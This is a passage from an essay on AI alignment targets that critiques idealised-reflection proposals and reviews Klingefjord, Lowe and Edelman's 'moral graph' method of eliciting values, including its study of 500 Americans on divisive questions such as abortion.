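The proposal also depends on separating people's mistakes from their values, which can't be done from their behaviour alone. On one account of Footbridge, ideal reflection would strengthen a rule against using people, and on the other it would remove an irrational aversion to pushing. Even a correct account of the person might not determine what they would conclude on reflection, because that could depend on which arguments they considered first.

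If the system produced a conclusion that almost everyone found repugnant, people also couldn't tell whether it was a moral truth they had missed or an error. They couldn't check it by reflecting under ideal conditions, because the proposal relies on a system precisely because nobody can do that.

### Values that people call wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose an alignment target that people can inspect today, partly because obeying the user is not enough. For example, a model that faithfully helped a political party win votes might, under competitive pressure, develop campaigns so persuasive that they damaged public debate.

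Klingefjord and colleagues also think that earlier attempts to collect values collected the wrong things. When a previous project asked the public to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, the popular ones included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues instead follow the philosopher Charles Taylor and define values as the criteria people use in choices that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, when you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting it to be quiet enough for a close conversation reflects something you value, while needing it to be open is only practical.

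Their method begins with a question someone might ask an AI system, such as how to handle disobedient children. A chatbot interviews participants about what the system should pay attention to in its answer, and records each value on a card. Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. Each link in the resulting "moral graph" consists of a context, a value, and another value that people judged wiser. A system could use the graph to find the values people consider wisest for a given question.

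Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it ranked another value above their own. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose towards the top, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

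This last result is the most encouraging, because it suggests a way for a minority's knowledge to count for more than its share of the vote. In 1850, a similar process might have brought out considerations that a poll would have obscured, but only if the organisers had invited enslaved people and the other participants had been willing to recognise their values as wiser. The other participants might have been unwilling, because judgments about wisdom can contain the same prejudices as judgments about acts.

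The approval figures show that people accepted the process, which matters if a system is going to affect them, but they don't show that the highest-ranked values are wiser. Participants also reported finishing with a clearer idea of what was important to them. The interview with the chatbot may have uncovered their values or partly created them.

The choice of abortion would surprise Mahlmann, who thinks opinions on such a charged subject are useless for studying the moral faculty. But Klingefjord and colleagues are collecting values that people can state and endorse, not trying to discover operative principles. Their aim is closer to what Rawls wanted from reflection than to what Mikhail wants from trolley cases. People also ask AI systems about abortion, so a system needs some way to answer.

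The method also makes some disagreements easier to handle. In one example, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. One participant valued helping her find actions that affirm her autonomy, and another valued helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. These values come from opposite political camps, but a single reply could honour both because the girl makes the decision and the system only advises her. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is less suited to conflicts in which one side must lose. If two patients need the last ventilator, no reply can save both, so a system that allocates it needs a principle for choosing between them.
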